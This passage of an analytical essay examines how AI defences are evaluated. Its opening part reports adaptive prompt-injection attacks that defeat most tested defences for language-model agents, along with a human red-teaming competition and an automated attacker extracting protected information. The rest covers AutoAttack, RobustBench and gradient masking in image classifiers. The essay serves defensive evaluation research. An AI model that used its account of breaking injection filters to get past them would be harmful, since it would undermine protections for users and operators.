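| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

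On GPT-5 Mini, the static test is useless. The stock attack never succeeds, even with no defence at all, so any defence added to this model would appear to work perfectly. The adaptive rates on the same model range from 47% to 81%. (The row for Protect AI leaves out some attack goals that could not be achieved with that filter in place, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

The table also qualifies the headline claim. The attack success rate is 90% or more against five of the seven defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but against none on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, which marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters, makes almost no difference on Gemini but appears to cut the success rate by 28 points on GPT-5 Mini. With only 80 scenarios, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 11 points either way, and Nasr and colleagues say that the search varies a lot from run to run.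 A longer search might also have closed the gap. Still, "broken" describes these defences better on Gemini than on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard, the most resistant filter on Gemini, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

Results for MELON, one of the secret-based checks, show roughly how much of the jump from static to adaptive success rates comes from knowing the defence and how much from searching harder. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the stock attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% with full knowledge of it. In this case, most of the increase came from persistence and feedback, and knowledge of the defence added the last 19 points.

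The human results also need careful interpretation. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each of the 29 scenarios that both the competition and the automated search covered, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But that result combines the successes of all participants. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

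The success rate per submission was much lower. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% with no defence. If submissions were independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 would still be $1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 87\%$. The crowd's result is the relevant one for judging whether a defence can be broken. But the participants didn't know there might be a defence, so the competition shows what many determined people can do by trial and error. It doesn't test attacks designed around a particular defence.

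Nasr and colleagues also left out defences in which the model fixes its plan of action before reading any untrusted text. An attack on such a system is bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. These defences suit only certain tasks, but because they were left out, we can infer little from the failure of all twelve defences tested about defences that restrict what the model can do.

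In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) complain that designers of rule-based controls outside the model mostly report results on static benchmarks, as the designers of the twelve defences did. They tested one such control, Progent, which checks every action the model tries to take against a set of permissions. On AgentDojo with a small open model, Progent cut the average success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-made adaptive attack did no better against Progent, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

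This is modest evidence for Progent. Narisetty and colleagues used a weak model and a single attack template, and they say a stronger, optimised attack has yet to be tried. The 2.6% also shows that an attack designed for a defence can be less effective than an older one. A sensible attacker would have kept using the standard attacks, so 4.2% is the more relevant figure.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an automated adaptive attacker for up to 500 rounds, trying to extract protected information. Every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed, though the strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds. An output filter let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. If the test had stopped after 200 rounds, the strongest model-based defences might have looked as good as the filter. If the 15,000 attacks were independent, zero leaks would put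 the filter's leak rate below about 0.02% at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of attack this attacker produced.

### The same test, or an equally hard one

Adaptive testing makes it harder to compare defences. Nasr and colleagues say their numbers are not necessarily comparable, because they followed each defence's own evaluation procedure. They also chose the attack separately for each defence. They report attack success rates of 98% against RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, and 71% against PIGuard, but these come from different tasks and attack methods, so the 27-point difference does not show which defence is more robust.

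Sometimes an adaptive attack can't be applied to every case in even one benchmark. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models that use tools, tested adaptive attacks that each need a place where the attacker can insert text and a goal that software can check. On one benchmark, only 212 of 622 cases (34%) were of the types it tested, and forcing the attack onto the others could have changed the threat model.

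It might seem that a fixed suite is at least fair. But compare two defences, each with its own true robustness and its own gap:

$$U_1 - U_2 = (R_1 - R_2) + (g_1 - g_2).$$

The ranking of two defences can be trusted only if the attacks overestimate the robustness of both by about the same amount, or if the difference between the overestimates is small compared with the difference in true robustness. Running identical attacks does not make the overestimates equal. Thermometer encoding lost its lead over plain adversarial training because its robustness had been overestimated by so much. A uniform test systematically favours whichever defence happens to disrupt the attacks in the suite.

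Adaptive attacks shrink the gap between a defence's measured and true robustness, but the size of the remaining gap depends on who attacked the defence and for how long. A defence that falls to 0% has no gap, because its true robustness can't be lower than zero, so we know exactly where it ranks. The remaining gap matters more for the defences that survive, which are the ones a reader would want to choose between. If one keeps 45% against one team and another keeps 40% against a different team, we have little reason to prefer the first.

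One partial solution is to fix the search procedure but let it adapt the attacks to each defence. The AgentDojo table roughly follows this approach, with the same search, scenarios and query limit in every row, so it is a fairer comparison than the rest of the study. But 800 queries may be more than enough against one defence and too few against another, so the gap between measured and true robustness may still differ between defences.

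### What fixed suites are good for

A fixed suite is much cheaper to run than a competition with 500 people. Anyone can also rerun it and get nearly the same result, whereas a second competition would have different participants. Repeatability is useful in ordinary engineering too, for example to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness.

Fixed attacks also catch weak defences, and they were enough to break some of those that failed in 2020. Ensemble Diversity, which trains several models to disagree in useful ways, had reported 48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues made PGD's steps three times larger, and accuracy fell to 26%. Using more steps lowered it to 10%, repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and adding another general-purpose attack lowered it to 0%. A fixed suite with sensible settings would have exposed this defence's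 weakness before publication. Tramèr and colleagues recommend running old attacks as a sanity check and object only to using them as the main evidence.

The more serious objection to adaptive testing is that it depends on the attacker's skill. Ten of the thirteen papers in the 2020 study contained adaptive evaluations, but these missed attacks that another team found with well-known tools. Designers may also have little motivation to break their own work. Newer adaptive benchmarks have the same limits. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a language model as the attacker, so it can only find attacks that this model can write and does not refuse to write. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows at most one search of up to ten rounds for each pairing of page and defence, and warns that an attacker could achieve higher success rates than it reports.

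For image classifiers, evaluators can partly check the attacker's skill. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes fitting a new two-class output to the defended model's unchanged internal features, so that an adversarial example is known to exist within the perturbation budget. The evaluator then runs the same attack on this altered model. If the attack finds no adversarial example there, its failure on the original model is very weak evidence of robustness. Success on the altered model is less informative, because the planted example may be easier to find than a natural one.

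Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that defences are judged unfairly, because an attack paper needs one success, often under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up across many models, datasets and attackers. When a designer claims robustness to every attack within a threat model, this asymmetry follows from the claim, and changing reviewing standards will not remove it. But a designer can make a narrower claim, such as that a filter stops some unsophisticated attackers, which Nasr and colleagues accept has practical value. If a company wants to know how many of last year's published attacks its filter blocks, a fixed collection of those attacks is the right test, and an adaptive attack would not measure that.

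## Does admitting only certain kinds of defence make a ranking valid?

Excluding the kinds of defence on which standard attacks tend to fail is one way to make a uniform test overestimate all defences by similar amounts. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) did this for image classifiers, and its public leaderboard is the strongest attempt so far to base a ranking on a fixed suite of attacks.

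RobustBench cites Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC, and its design avoids the main faults he found. Each leaderboard covers one dataset and one threat model. On the best-known one, for CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The attacks run directly on the submitted model with white-box access, and a picture counts as correct only if every attack fails on it. Designers normally have to submit the trained model so that the RobustBench team can run the test.

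### Four attacks with no settings to choose

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the attack suite, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They noticed that even designers who tried to follow the field's guidelines often evaluated their defences badly. They blamed this on the lack of a reliable test that needed no tuning for each new defence. They traced many failures of PGD, the standard attack, to its fixed step size and its loss function.

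Their replacement, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check. After each halving, it restarts from the best picture found so far. The search therefore starts broadly and ends with small refinements, and the user chooses only the number of steps.

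The first attack in the suite is Auto-PGD with the usual loss, cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For a picture whose correct class is $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, every $p_i$ in this formula is close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. A designer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by 1,000. The model's answers stay the same, but the attack no longer has a gradient to follow.

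The second attack is Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). While the model still classifies the picture correctly, this loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three highest scores in descending order. If the correct class scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −2/5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 changes nothing, because the factor cancels. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that aims at one particular wrong class, and runs it for nine such classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

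The attack's loss function can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the new DLR loss. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with DLR, so most of the drop came from the loss rather than the automatic step size.

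The other two attacks were already published and search differently. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. It uses gradients too, but can succeed on some models where PGD fails. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead makes random changes to the picture, up to 5,000 times, keeping those that bring the model closer to a mistake.

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed. This saves time and, apart from random variation, gives the same result as running all four on every picture and taking the worst case. The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows why the suite needs this variety. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it with a smoothed gradient.

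| Attack on k-Winners-Take-All | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, worst case on each picture | 18.50% |

FAB failed on every picture, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best. The combined figure is about two points lower than Square Attack's because another attack succeeded on some of the pictures where Square Attack failed.

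Croce and Hein kept all the settings the same across datasets, models and distance measures, so the result doesn't depend on who runs the test. It also hardly varies between runs. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of four models with four random seeds, the standard deviation was never above 0.02 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the FGSM code in DEEPSEC. This precision helps detect small changes, but an attack can miss the same adversarial examples every time.

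### How far published scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the models' designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than its designers had reported using an attack with 180 restarts, which needed far more computation. A version of AutoAttack for randomised models lowered all nine of the published figures that Croce and Hein checked, seven of them by more than 10 points.

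Some of the small differences may be due to sampling, because some designers had tested only a subset of the images. But many differences were large enough to change the ranking. Among 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the highest published score fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, which put that model 17th. The second-highest fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, which put its model 22nd. The model with the third-highest published score lost only three points and moved into first place. So a fixed suite can correct a badly wrong ranking based on designers' own evaluations.

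### Three rules of admission

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions, each of which excludes a kind of model that AutoAttack can't test reliably.

The first rule is that the model's gradients must generally not be zero. Thermometer encoding breaks this rule, as do other defences that round or re-encode the pixels. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks depend on gradients, which leaves only Square Attack for these defences, and gradient-free attacks are usually less effective. An evaluator can use BPDA, which replaces the rounding or encoding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. But the evaluator has to choose a suitable approximation for each defence, which is hard to standardise.

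Under the second rule, the model must always give the same answer for the same picture. If a model is random, it isn't clear what robust accuracy means. A model that classifies an altered picture correctly 90% of the time will probably pass a single test, but an attacker who can submit the picture 20 times has a $1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$ chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Randomness also makes the gradient noisy, so evaluators usually average it over many runs, which often works but is not always enough.

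A recent randomised defence shows how AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, a higher score than any on RobustBench. Accuracy under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, was 81.81%, so the usual comparison gave no sign of gradient masking. But accuracy fell to 70.59% on adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network and replayed on the defended one, so AutoAttack had overestimated the model's robustness by at least six points. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further, and they don't claim a direct comparison with RobustBench.

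The third rule excludes models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture they classify. For example, a defence may search for a cleaned-up version of the picture before classifying it. To attack it with gradients, the evaluator has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of that search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. The evaluator usually needs an attack with a loss written for that particular defence.

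Croce and colleagues accept that some excluded defences may be useful, since randomness can improve robustness and some random models come with proven guarantees. They also admit that the rules may discourage research on the excluded kinds of defence, and promise to lift them once reliable standard tests exist. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list the same three rules in the project's online description, which was still current in May 2026.

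### Warning flags and a second score

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three rules. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than 10 points further than the gradient-based attacks did, which is a sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues then used 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of a single run, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

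They turned this case into a general check. AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, and the leaderboard marks the model's score as potentially unreliable. Other automatic warnings appear if a model seems to violate the admission rules.

The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has found. The ranking follows this column, and anyone can submit a stronger attack, so a model's rank can fall years after it was first tested. RobustBench therefore combines a fixed suite with adaptive testing, since every model gets the same minimum test and some are tested further.

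### A defence built to defeat AutoAttack

Two reviewers of Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study of thirteen defences thought AutoAttack refuted the study's main argument, because adaptive attacks might be unnecessary if an automatic suite could break so many defences. Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack was a strong baseline but that its results supported their view.

They first pointed out that AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 19% accuracy, while their own attack reduced it to 0%. The comparison is indirect because, according to a note on RobustBench, their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network, which had also been trained on adversarial examples. The best evidence on the network tested with AutoAttack is a fall in accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, which is still enough to show that AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples.

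Tramèr and colleagues' second point was that AutoAttack applies only to ordinary classifiers, but five of the thirteen defences they studied were detectors. The hard part of attacking a detector is finding a loss that rewards both changing the answer and avoiding rejection, and AutoAttack cannot find one automatically. They added that most of the defences on which AutoAttack had been tried use adversarial training. This changes how the model learns but not how it classifies a picture afterwards, so an adaptive attack usually has nothing to adapt to.

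Finally, they explained how to build a weak defence that AutoAttack can't break. The designer starts with a model on which query-based attacks do badly and adds a component that blocks the gradients. PGD then fails because it has no gradient, and the query-based attacks still do badly. Tramèr and colleagues count FAB as a query-based attack, but it also needs gradients, so only Square Attack has to do badly on the original model.

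One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's results has 93.79% accuracy without an attack, 71.43% under Square Attack and only 0.53% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. Suppose its designer adds a first layer that rounds each colour value to the nearest of the 256 standard levels. Stored pictures already use these levels, so the layer leaves them unchanged. But the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the three gradient-based attacks would find almost no adversarial examples. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack would then be about 71%, which would put it in the top five on RobustBench.

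An attacker could defeat this defence by leaving out the rounding layer, running Auto-PGD on the rest of the model, and rounding the resulting images. The rounded images would stay within the budget, because 8/255 is exactly eight levels. Most of them should still fool the model, so the defence's true robust accuracy would be close to zero.

RobustBench's first rule excludes this defence. The defence would also trigger the warning flag, because Square Attack would lower its accuracy by more than 20 points after the other attacks had failed. The rules also exclude two of the other defences that Tramèr and colleagues mention in their reply: ME-Net, which uses randomness, and a generative classifier that optimises at test time. So the admission rules deal well with much of their objection, but the ranking provides no information about the excluded defences.

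They don't answer all of it. A designer could replace the rounding layer with a smooth but very steep staircase. Its gradient would never be exactly zero, but it would still be a poor guide to where the adversarial examples are. The model would be deterministic and have no optimisation loop, so it would arguably satisfy all three rules. The rules exclude only some causes of gradient masking. If Square Attack also failed completely, there would be no warning flag.

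### What stronger attacks have changed

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench for ℓ∞ changes had 99 rows. For 16 of them, some other evaluation had found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack had. In 11 cases the difference was at most 0.13 points, and the lower figure came from the designers, who had added one more general-purpose attack. In four cases the difference was more than two points. These four are k-Winners-Take-All and three models that add a component to an existing robust network.

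MeanSparse is a component that suppresses small deviations of the network's internal signals from their average. Stable Neural ODE adds a block designed to pull slightly altered inputs back towards the same internal state. The table compares each extended model with the network it was built on, and includes a third MeanSparse model from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 categories.

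| Added component and dataset | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, the added component appeared to improve robustness in all four cases, but after the stronger attacks, every extended model scored below its original network. The attack on MeanSparse still used Auto-PGD, with BPDA to get gradients past the new component. The attack on Stable Neural ODE was even simpler. It added adversarial examples computed on the original network and replayed on the extended one. These results remove the evidence that the components helped, but we can't conclude that the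 components made the networks less robust, because the original networks may not have faced equally strong attacks.

The corrections also put MeanSparse second on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it would be first by AutoAttack alone. RobustBench had flagged Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All as potentially unreliable, but not MeanSparse. The flag can detect a problem only when Square Attack finds examples that the gradient-based attacks missed.

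Three of the five highest AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 later fell by more than two points, compared with one of the other 94. We would expect this if choosing models for their high scores also selects those whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates most. But outside researchers also have more reason to attack a model near the top. For the 83 rows where the two columns agree, the table doesn't show whether stronger attacks failed or nobody tried any.

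Neither leaderboard had an entry dated 2025 or 2026, so neither had corrections to defences from those years. Croce and colleagues describe the leaderboard online as actively maintained, but the latest item under "News" is from May 2022. A defence published in the last two years may be better than everything in the table, or may have a flaw that AutoAttack can't detect.

### What a place in the ranking supports

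AutoAttack probably overestimates the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks only slightly. Adding another strong attack usually lowers the score by less than a tenth of a point. On the CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues, Croce and colleagues found that the three best attacks gave results within 0.07 points of one another. These attacks are similar and might all miss the same examples, but this is less likely because many different researchers have attacked the model over several years.

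Certified robustness provides a stricter check in two cases. One model on the MNIST digits has 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robustness by at most 0.64 points. On CIFAR-10, the model in 92nd place has an AutoAttack score of 32.64% and a proven lower bound of 32.24%. Both models were trained to make such proofs possible, so the gap could be larger for other networks. The second bound also proves that the 92nd model is more robust than every model ranked below it, since their upper bounds are all 29.35% or less. The rest of the order depends on the assumption that the overestimates are small or similar across models.

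If that assumption holds, a large difference in rank between two ordinary networks is good evidence that one is more robust than the other against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, though not that 8/255 is a sensible limit. Small differences are much weaker evidence. With 10,000 test pictures, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because they use the same pictures. The models in 16th and 17th place both score 64.20%.

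The ranking also compares finished models, not the methods behind them. The paper *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* has four entries that each used a million extra synthetic images in training. The largest network has 64.58% robust accuracy and is in 15th place, and the smallest has 56.66% and is in 53rd. A designer with a better method could easily rank below one who had the computing power to train a larger network. RobustBench lists the network type and marks the use of extra data so that readers can take these differences into account.

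A high rank on RobustBench supports only the claim that a model has withstood the attacks tried so far, under one threat model, better than most other admitted models. It doesn't show that the model is more robust than a detector or a randomised defence, since the admission rules exclude both. If the model has an unusual added component, the claim is weak until someone has attacked that component directly.

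## Can results under different threat models be combined into one score?

A model's rank on RobustBench applies to only one threat model, and a real attacker may not keep to it. This is one reason to test a model under several threat models and combine the results, as DEEPSEC did with its averages. The meaning of the combined score depends on how the threat models overlap and how the platform combines the results.

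### What each distance lets an attacker change

The usual distances can disagree completely about the size of a change. Suppose one attacker shifts every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, and another turns a single black pixel white. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the changes measure as follows:

| Change | ℓ0 (pixels altered) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value shifts by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
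| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

The ℓ2 lengths are almost equal, but the white pixel is 32 times as large a change in ℓ∞ as the overall shift. A limit on ℓ∞ allows every pixel to change, but only by a small amount. A limit on ℓ0 allows changes of any size, but only in a few pixels. A limit on ℓ2 allows many small changes or a few larger ones, as long as the total length stays small.

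A defence can therefore work well under one distance and be useless under another. The digits in MNIST are mostly pure black and white, so a defence can round every pixel to black or white before classifying the picture. This removes most changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) confirms that such methods work well against ℓ∞ attacks. But an ℓ0 attacker turns a few pixels from black to white, and rounding doesn't undo those changes.

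Robustness sometimes carries over from one threat model to another. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes also did well under ℓ2 attacks. This result applies to the networks and budgets they tested, and the definitions of the distances don't guarantee it in general.

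### What an average across threat models means

Carlini objected that DEEPSEC's average describes an attacker who picks a threat model at random, with odds that depend on how many attacks of each kind the suite contains. Those odds can decide the ranking. Suppose a suite has 11 ℓ∞ attacks and 7 ℓ2 attacks. Defence A keeps 80% accuracy under each ℓ∞ attack and 40% under each ℓ2 attack, while defence B keeps 60% and 70%. A's average is 64.4% and B's is 63.9%. If the suite gains another ℓ2 attack with the same results as the other seven, A's average falls to 63.2% and B's rises to 64.2%. B then ranks higher, although neither defence has changed and the added attack provides no new information about either.

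DEEPSEC's table for CIFAR-10 shows how much the method of combining results can matter. Ling and colleagues marked NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, as best on average. It competed with IGR, which trains a model to have small gradients so that small changes to a picture have little effect.

| How the scores are combined | NAT | IGR | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all attacks | 82.2% | 75.6% | NAT |
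| Worst single attack, leaving out FGSM at ε = 0.2 | 68.0% | 69.9% | IGR |
| Worst single attack, all attacks included | 52.7% | 51.6% | NAT |

The worst-case ranking depends on one of the table's 19 rows. Leaving that row out raises the averages only slightly, to about 83.8% and 76.9%. The row uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, about six times the usual limit. Whether it belongs in the comparison depends on whether a person would still recognise the original object in the altered image, which no method of averaging can determine.

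All these scores come from attacks built against an undefended model and then replayed on the defended ones, so they don't show which defence is better. The worst-case leads, 1.9 and 1.1 points, are also too small to mean much, because with at most 1,000 pictures per row, each score has a margin of error of about three points. The two defences are roughly tied on the worst single attack but differ by more than six points in their average scores.

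Averaging across different levels of attacker access has a similar problem. Dong and colleagues tested RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. BIM follows the model's gradient, averaged over the random noise in RSE's case. The other three attacks only query the model for its scores.

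| Attack | Access | TRADES | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | White-box | 56.8% | 23.5% |
| NES | Black-box | 66.7% | 79.7% |
| SPSA | Black-box | 64.9% | 78.7% |
| NATTACK | Black-box | 55.8% | 48.6% |

RSE wins on average over the three black-box attacks, by 69% to 62%. But a black-box attacker can choose NATTACK, under which TRADES is seven points ahead, and a white-box attacker can use BIM, under which TRADES is 33 points ahead. Dong and colleagues conclude that randomised defences are "quite resistant" to attacks that rely on queries. For RSE, that describes NES and SPSA much better than NATTACK. (In fairness, RSE's designers intended it for ℓ2 changes, so none of these tests refutes their claim.)

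An average would be the right summary if we knew how often attackers use each method. A company that logs attacks on its spam filter might have such figures, though they may stop being accurate once attackers notice which methods work. A platform's list of attacks doesn't show how often each one is used.

### The worst case over several threat models

Instead of averaging, an evaluator can let the attacker choose the threat model separately for each picture. The result is called union accuracy. With a budget $\varepsilon_p$ for each distance $p$, it is

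$$R_{\cup} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{p}\;\min_{x':\,\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big].$$

Union accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change of every kind. *RAMP* (2024), which proposes a training method for several distances at once, uses union accuracy as its main measure.

To calculate union accuracy, the share of pictures a model classifies correctly under every threat model, an evaluator has to record the outcome for each picture under each threat model. A table that lists only the accuracy under each one isn't enough. If a model is 70% accurate under ℓ2 attacks and 60% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks, its union accuracy could be as high as 60%, if every picture that survives the ℓ∞ attacks also survives the ℓ2 attacks, or as low as 30%, if no picture is misclassified under both.

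Accuracy under one type of attack can be much higher than union accuracy. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a defence for CIFAR-100 with 28.40% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, where ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes to the colour values. Its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is 18.23%. So about 10% of the test pictures, more than a third of those that survived the ℓ1 attacks, failed under at least one of the others.

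Union accuracy still depends on which budgets the evaluator chooses. *S2O* (2026), a paper on another training method, reports CIFAR-10 results for two sets of budgets. The first allows 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Shifting all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 attacker can make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker can. Including the ℓ∞ budget therefore allows no new changes, though the ℓ∞ tests may find adversarial examples that the ℓ2 attacks missed. The second set allows 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2. Neither of these budgets includes the other, because the ℓ∞ attacker can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by more than 8/255.

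Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, raise a different objection, which is that one very hard attack can dominate the union. If even the best possible model could only guess under that attack, every model would have a low union accuracy, however well it did elsewhere. To correct for this, they divide the accuracy of a model $h$ under each attack $P$ by the best accuracy that any model could achieve under it:

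$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P) = 100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

A model that keeps 30% accuracy under an attack where 60% is achievable gets a ratio of 50. Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so Dai and colleagues train a small network against each attack and use its accuracy instead.

Their platform runs nine types of attack at 20 strengths each against 16 CIFAR-10 models. The types include ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, and changes to the compressed JPEG version of the picture. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio, and another by their lowest. The highest average ratio is 67.76, but the highest worst-case ratio is 3.30. The top three models on the worst-case leaderboard rank fourth, fifth and sixth on the average leaderboard.

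Dai and colleagues conclude that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case. The highest ratio, 3.30, means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. But this result depends on how strong the attacks in the range are. The ℓ∞ attacks go up to ε = 0.1, a budget that Carlini criticised as too large to be meaningful when DEEPSEC used it. Without the strongest attacks, the worst-case ratios would be the same or higher. The ranking of the top models isn't very useful either, because models with ratios of 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47 all fail almost completely under at least one attack.

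The average ratio has a different weakness, which is that it gives each of the 180 attacks and the unaltered pictures the same weight, so it still describes an attacker who chooses at random. It improves on DEEPSEC because every type of attack has 20 strengths, so no type gets extra weight because someone has implemented more versions of it. But the weights still depend on which nine types the builders chose to include.

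The choice between the two scores also affects general findings about training. When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of defence for longer, its average ratio mostly rose while its worst-case ratio fell. They traced the fall to elastic attacks, which move pixels around smoothly; the worst-case ratio rose under every other attack type. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio but made little difference to the worst-case ratio, so only the average supports the general claim that more training data improves robustness.

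Each additional threat model also takes computing time that could have gone into a more thorough attack under the others. To save time, Dai and colleagues use only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The two they leave out include Square Attack, which RobustBench's warning flag depends on.

Union accuracy is the worst-case accuracy against an attacker who must choose one kind of change per picture, but only an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who can mix them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* considers an attacker who uses part of the ℓ∞ budget and part of the rotation budget on the same picture. The paper proves that mixing different ℓp changes gives no advantage if the model is locally linear, meaning that small changes in its input produce proportional changes in its output. But mixing ℓ∞ noise with spatial changes is provably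 stronger than using either alone.

### Showing every budget

Even when a platform uses a single distance measure, its designers have to decide how large a change to allow (the budget, ε). Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget instead of choosing one value. For each image, they search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, and the curve shows the share of images on which the attack fails at each ε.

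The single numbers that people usually report can be read off this curve. Let $d(x)$ be the smallest change to picture $x$ that causes a mistake. Then

$$R(\varepsilon)=\Pr[d(x)>\varepsilon]\quad\text{and}\quad\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}[d(x)].$$

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the height of the curve at that budget, the median of $d$ is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%, and the mean of $d$ is the area under the curve. Averaging over budgets therefore also means choosing which part of the curve to count.

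The ranking of two defences can change with the perturbation size ε, which a single number does not show. PGD-AT (adversarial training with PGD) and TRADES use similar training. PGD-AT keeps 48.3% accuracy under BIM at 8/255 and has a median distance of 0.030, while TRADES keeps 56.8% and has a median distance of 0.037. TRADES is better on both measures, but on the full curves for white-box attacks it is ahead at ε = 0.05 and behind at ε = 0.15.

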